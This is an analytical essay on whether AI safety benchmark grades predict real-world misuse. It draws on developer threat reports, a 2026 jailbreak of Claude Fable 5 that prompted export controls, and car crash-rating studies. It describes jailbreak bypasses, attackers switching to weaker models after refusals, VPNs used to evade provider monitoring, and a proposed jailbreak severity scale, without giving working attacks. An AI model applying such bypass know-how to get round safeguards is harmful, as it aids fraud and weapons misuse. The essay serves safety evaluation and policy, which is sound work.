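Much of the public evidence on misuse comes from developers' own threat reports. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules (OpenAI, 2025). A company that looks harder will find more misuse, and each company decides what to publish. The reports are useful for learning how people misuse chatbots, but these differences make them a poor guide to which chatbot people misuse most.

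### Attackers who go elsewhere

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT.

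A benchmark would have counted that refusal as a success. The user's reports described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on its own computers. OpenAI doesn't show that one of those models planned the Takaichi campaign, and the staff may have planned it themselves. The campaign doesn't seem to have achieved much. The most-viewed meme that investigators found on one art site had 108 views, and the YouTube videos had fewer than ten each.

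Switching between chatbots also affects how to read any future comparison of grades with incidents. Suppose 1,000 people want help with fraud, and half of them start with chatbot A and half with chatbot B. A stops 90 percent of the people who try it, and B stops 10 percent. Everyone stopped by A then tries B, and everyone stopped by B gives up.

| | Succeed with A | Succeed with B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
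| As described | 50 | 855 | 905 |
| A improves and stops 99% | 5 | 896 | 901 |
| B improves and stops 50% | 50 | 475 | 525 |

Product A's improvement cuts successful fraud on A by 90 percent but total fraud by less than 1 percent. A study that counted incidents for each product would find that grades predicted them very well, because attackers concentrate on the weak product. That finding would not show that better grades for the strongest products would make the public much safer.

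The number of attackers who switch products depends on how much easier the next one is to misuse, and FAR.AI's tests found large differences even among flagship models. Some people will give up after a refusal, but they can't be counted in a threat report because they leave no campaign to investigate.

### Misuse that needs no jailbreak

Much of what criminals ask a chatbot to do is ordinary office work. OpenAI banned a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and analyze their accounts. Their messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, although OpenAI could not verify this.

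Another group, which posed as law firms that recover money for fraud victims, used ChatGPT mostly for translation. There is no reason for a safety benchmark to count a translated message as a violation, and a model that refused to translate would be useless to honest customers who need translations. But the group also got ChatGPT to produce a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. A stricter model with a better grade might have refused requests like that one, but the scam might still have continued.

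The influence campaigns that OpenAI exposed on October 8, 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* show a similar pattern. Russian operators ran a fake research center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content.

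Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the center's published material appeared to be original research by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians. However, the operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. The Iranian campaign invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026).

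Other attackers do rely on jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can get help with weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too. Resistance to jailbreaks matters a great deal in such cases, so a grade should be more closely related to misuse that requires specialist technical help than to fraud or propaganda, where an attacker can get most of what he needs with ordinary requests.

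### What happens after the answer

A provider can stop someone after the model has answered. The scammers pasted whole conversations into ChatGPT and had it write daily reports on each victim, with an estimate of how much money they could take. An investigator who sees this across an account can recognize a fraud that no single translation would reveal. This kind of monitoring doesn't improve a product's AILuminate grade.

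Monitoring has limits too. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the operators of the fake research center got around this with VPNs, which hide a user's location. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider monitors how they use it.

The damage also depends on the attacker's resources, such as an existing audience. In a case linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, a user generated seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. A judge model labeling the posts would have counted each of them once, regardless of how many views it got.

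OpenAI rates the reach of influence campaigns on a scale from 1 to 6. The Rybar campaign used ChatGPT to write posts, and OpenAI put it at the top of category 3. The Russian research center used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork, but OpenAI put it in category 5, the highest it has given to a campaign it disrupted. In these two cases, the amount of propaganda ChatGPT wrote didn't predict how far the campaign spread, though two cases can't establish a trend.

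A rough formula for the harm done with a product brings these factors together:

harm = attempts × share that succeed × share that monitoring misses × harm added per success

A grade estimates only the share of attempts that succeed, and only for the benchmark's own prompts. Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts on a popular chatbot, 2 percent succeed, and monitoring misses a fifth of those, leaving 400 incidents. A less popular chatbot faces 3,000 attempts, 20 percent succeed, and monitoring misses half of those, leaving 300. An attempt on the second chatbot is 25 times as likely to succeed and go undetected, yet that chatbot has fewer incidents.

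### The Claude Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, a single reported jailbreak helped take a leading AI model off the market. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, together with Claude Mythos 5. Both share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

Amazon researchers then found the bypass described earlier, which got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstruct what followed from interviews with people on several sides. Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, but stressed that the cyber capabilities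 of other companies' leading models also worried him.

On June 12, the government demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A Commerce Department letter that day required a license before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1.

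### What part the jailbreak played

Officials and their advisers gave the jailbreak as the reason for the order when it was issued. That day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted an administration official who attributed the decision to another company's claim that it had jailbroken Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware, the presidential adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

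A month later, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, described the decision differently. He told a congressional hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that it did not need their review.

Officials had other worries. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had given more organizations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. In its headline about the Commerce letter, teiss described the risk as diversion of the models to foreign military intelligence.

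The jailbreak therefore looks like the trigger for the order, but probably not its only cause. This is hard to confirm from the letter, which gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The two sides also dispute what happened before the order. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, while an official complains that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

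### How severe was it?

Anthropic and the government never publicly agreed on how serious the bypass was. Anthropic considered it minor because weaker models could produce the same results. Officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. According to a Politico report relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, officials felt they had "proof" and called the controls a last resort. Two weeks into the dispute, the think tank CNAS still described the severity as contested in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026).

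Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This verdict comes through the company being tested and covers the safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the Amazon bypass would have helped an attacker.

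CNAS also cites a finding in Anthropic's documentation for Fable that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agents within days. Expert testers had therefore broken some of Fable's safeguards quickly. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because CNAS does not call this one universal.

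The dispute led to proposals for rating jailbreaks on a common scale. Anthropic published a draft with five levels, from informational to critical, and CNAS suggested criteria for a government process:

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| On how many tasks does the jailbreak work? | Breadth | Universality |
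| How much work does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | |
| How easily can others get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it work in long conversations and with agents? | | Depth |

In Anthropic's draft, the scores on the four criteria add up to a provisional level. Reviewers may raise that level if they think it understates the danger, but cannot lower it.

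If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon bypass belongs at the bottom level, because it gave attackers nothing beyond existing tools. But Anthropic wrote the scale after the event and ran the tests itself, and it has an obvious interest in the result because its product is off the market. An official who believed the bypass gave attackers something new would reject the score for capability gain, which would change the rest of the calculation. With the scale, both sides could at least have seen what they disagreed about, and an independent laboratory could have settled it by running the same tasks on other models.

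### Would a grade have helped?

MLCommons had not graded Fable, and FAR.AI published its results a month too late for the officials to use. Even if the officials had had an excellent grade on June 12, it would not have covered the one new attack that worried them.

They needed to know what the bypass let someone do that other available tools did not, how many people could reproduce it and how soon Anthropic could block it. A violation rate doesn't measure any of these things. The disputed behavior would also have been hard to grade, because defenders find vulnerabilities as part of their daily work. AILuminate uses clear-cut prompts, which avoid such borderline cases.

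A common test could have helped with a different question, which is whether Fable was unusually weak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the industry could hardly release anything. Bayes' rule gives this argument some support. Take a market in which 30 percent of products are strong. Suppose that soon after launch somebody finds a narrow jailbreak in 95 percent of the strong products and in all of the weak ones. The chance that a product with a reported jailbreak is strong is then:

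(0.95 × 0.30) ÷ (0.95 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.70) ≈ 0.29

A jailbreak report lowers the estimate only from 30 to 29 percent, because nearly every product would have one. Failing a minimum standard is much stronger evidence, since many products pass. With comparable results for Fable and its rivals, officials could have seen whether Fable alone was weak or all the products shared the problem.

That comparison would not have settled what to do. A model with better safeguards than its rivals can still be more dangerous if it is much better at hacking, and officials could reasonably hold it to a higher standard. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. No grade certifies that a model has such safeguards, and AI security experts know of no way to build them.

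Anthropic says that the new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. AILuminate would not have recorded this increase, because it counts only violating answers.

### How car researchers checked their ratings

MLCommons compares its grades to car safety ratings, and researchers have checked some of those ratings against real crashes. *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes* (Teoh and Lund, 2011) studied ratings from a test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers. Teoh and Lund used US records for 2000 to 2009 to calculate the share of drivers in left-side crashes who died, and adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight.

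Drivers of vehicles rated good were 70 percent less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The reduction was 64 percent for vehicles rated acceptable and 49 percent for those rated marginal. Death risk fell with each higher rating, and Teoh and Lund could tell buyers roughly how much each step reduced that risk.

A rating can predict one outcome much better than another. Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall (2010) compared European car safety ratings with crashes in Sweden in *Comparison between Euro NCAP test results and real-world crash data*. People in five-star cars had a 68 percent lower risk of fatal injury than people in two-star cars, though with a wide margin of error. Their risk of being injured at all was only about 10 percent lower. An AI grade might similarly track how often attackers get harmful text but be only weakly related to how much money their victims lose.

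Both studies compared people who had already been in a crash. A side-impact rating doesn't predict how often a car's owner will crash, and it isn't meant to. Similarly, an AI grade should be judged by whether attempts to misuse a well-graded product succeed less often, not by the product's total number of incidents. In the two-chatbot example, the popular chatbot would easily pass this test despite having more incidents.

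The same study of chatbots would need several kinds of data that nobody collects in one place:

| In the crash studies | For AI products | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The car's model and its rating | The exact version and filters in use on the day, with their grade | Providers can change filters without changing the product's name |
| Deaths and injuries in public records | Losses and injuries recorded by police, banks or hospitals | A victim rarely knows which model the attacker used |
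| Drivers involved in similar crashes | Serious attempts at misuse, including the failures | Only the provider can see them, and nobody can for models that people run themselves |
| The driver's age and the vehicle's weight | The attacker's skill, resources and goal | Investigators have to infer these from behavior |

For AI products, researchers would also have to know where attackers went after a refusal. Car researchers didn't need to know which other cars a driver had considered, because hardly anyone chooses a car intending to crash it.

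Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would publish the frequency and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long the developer took to fix them. Those figures would let readers compare grades with the flaws researchers report, but wouldn't show how many criminals had tried to exploit a flaw or what happened to the victims.

Detecting a link between grades and misuse would also take many incidents. Suppose two groups of products face the same number of serious attempts, and better grades halve the success rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 50 successful incidents in the worse-graded group and 25 in the better-graded one. OpenAI's 40 networks in 20 months cover only one company, include many kinds of misuse and come without a count of failed attempts. Researchers would probably have to pool records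 from several developers, after agreeing on what counts as an incident.

Developers could learn something sooner by comparing how often serious attempts succeed in the weeks before and after they strengthen a filter, using the same definition of success and the same level of monitoring. With competitors' help, they could also check whether blocked users moved to other companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum has already brokered an agreement under which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other members share information about jailbreaks, but tracking blocked users across companies would raise additional privacy questions.
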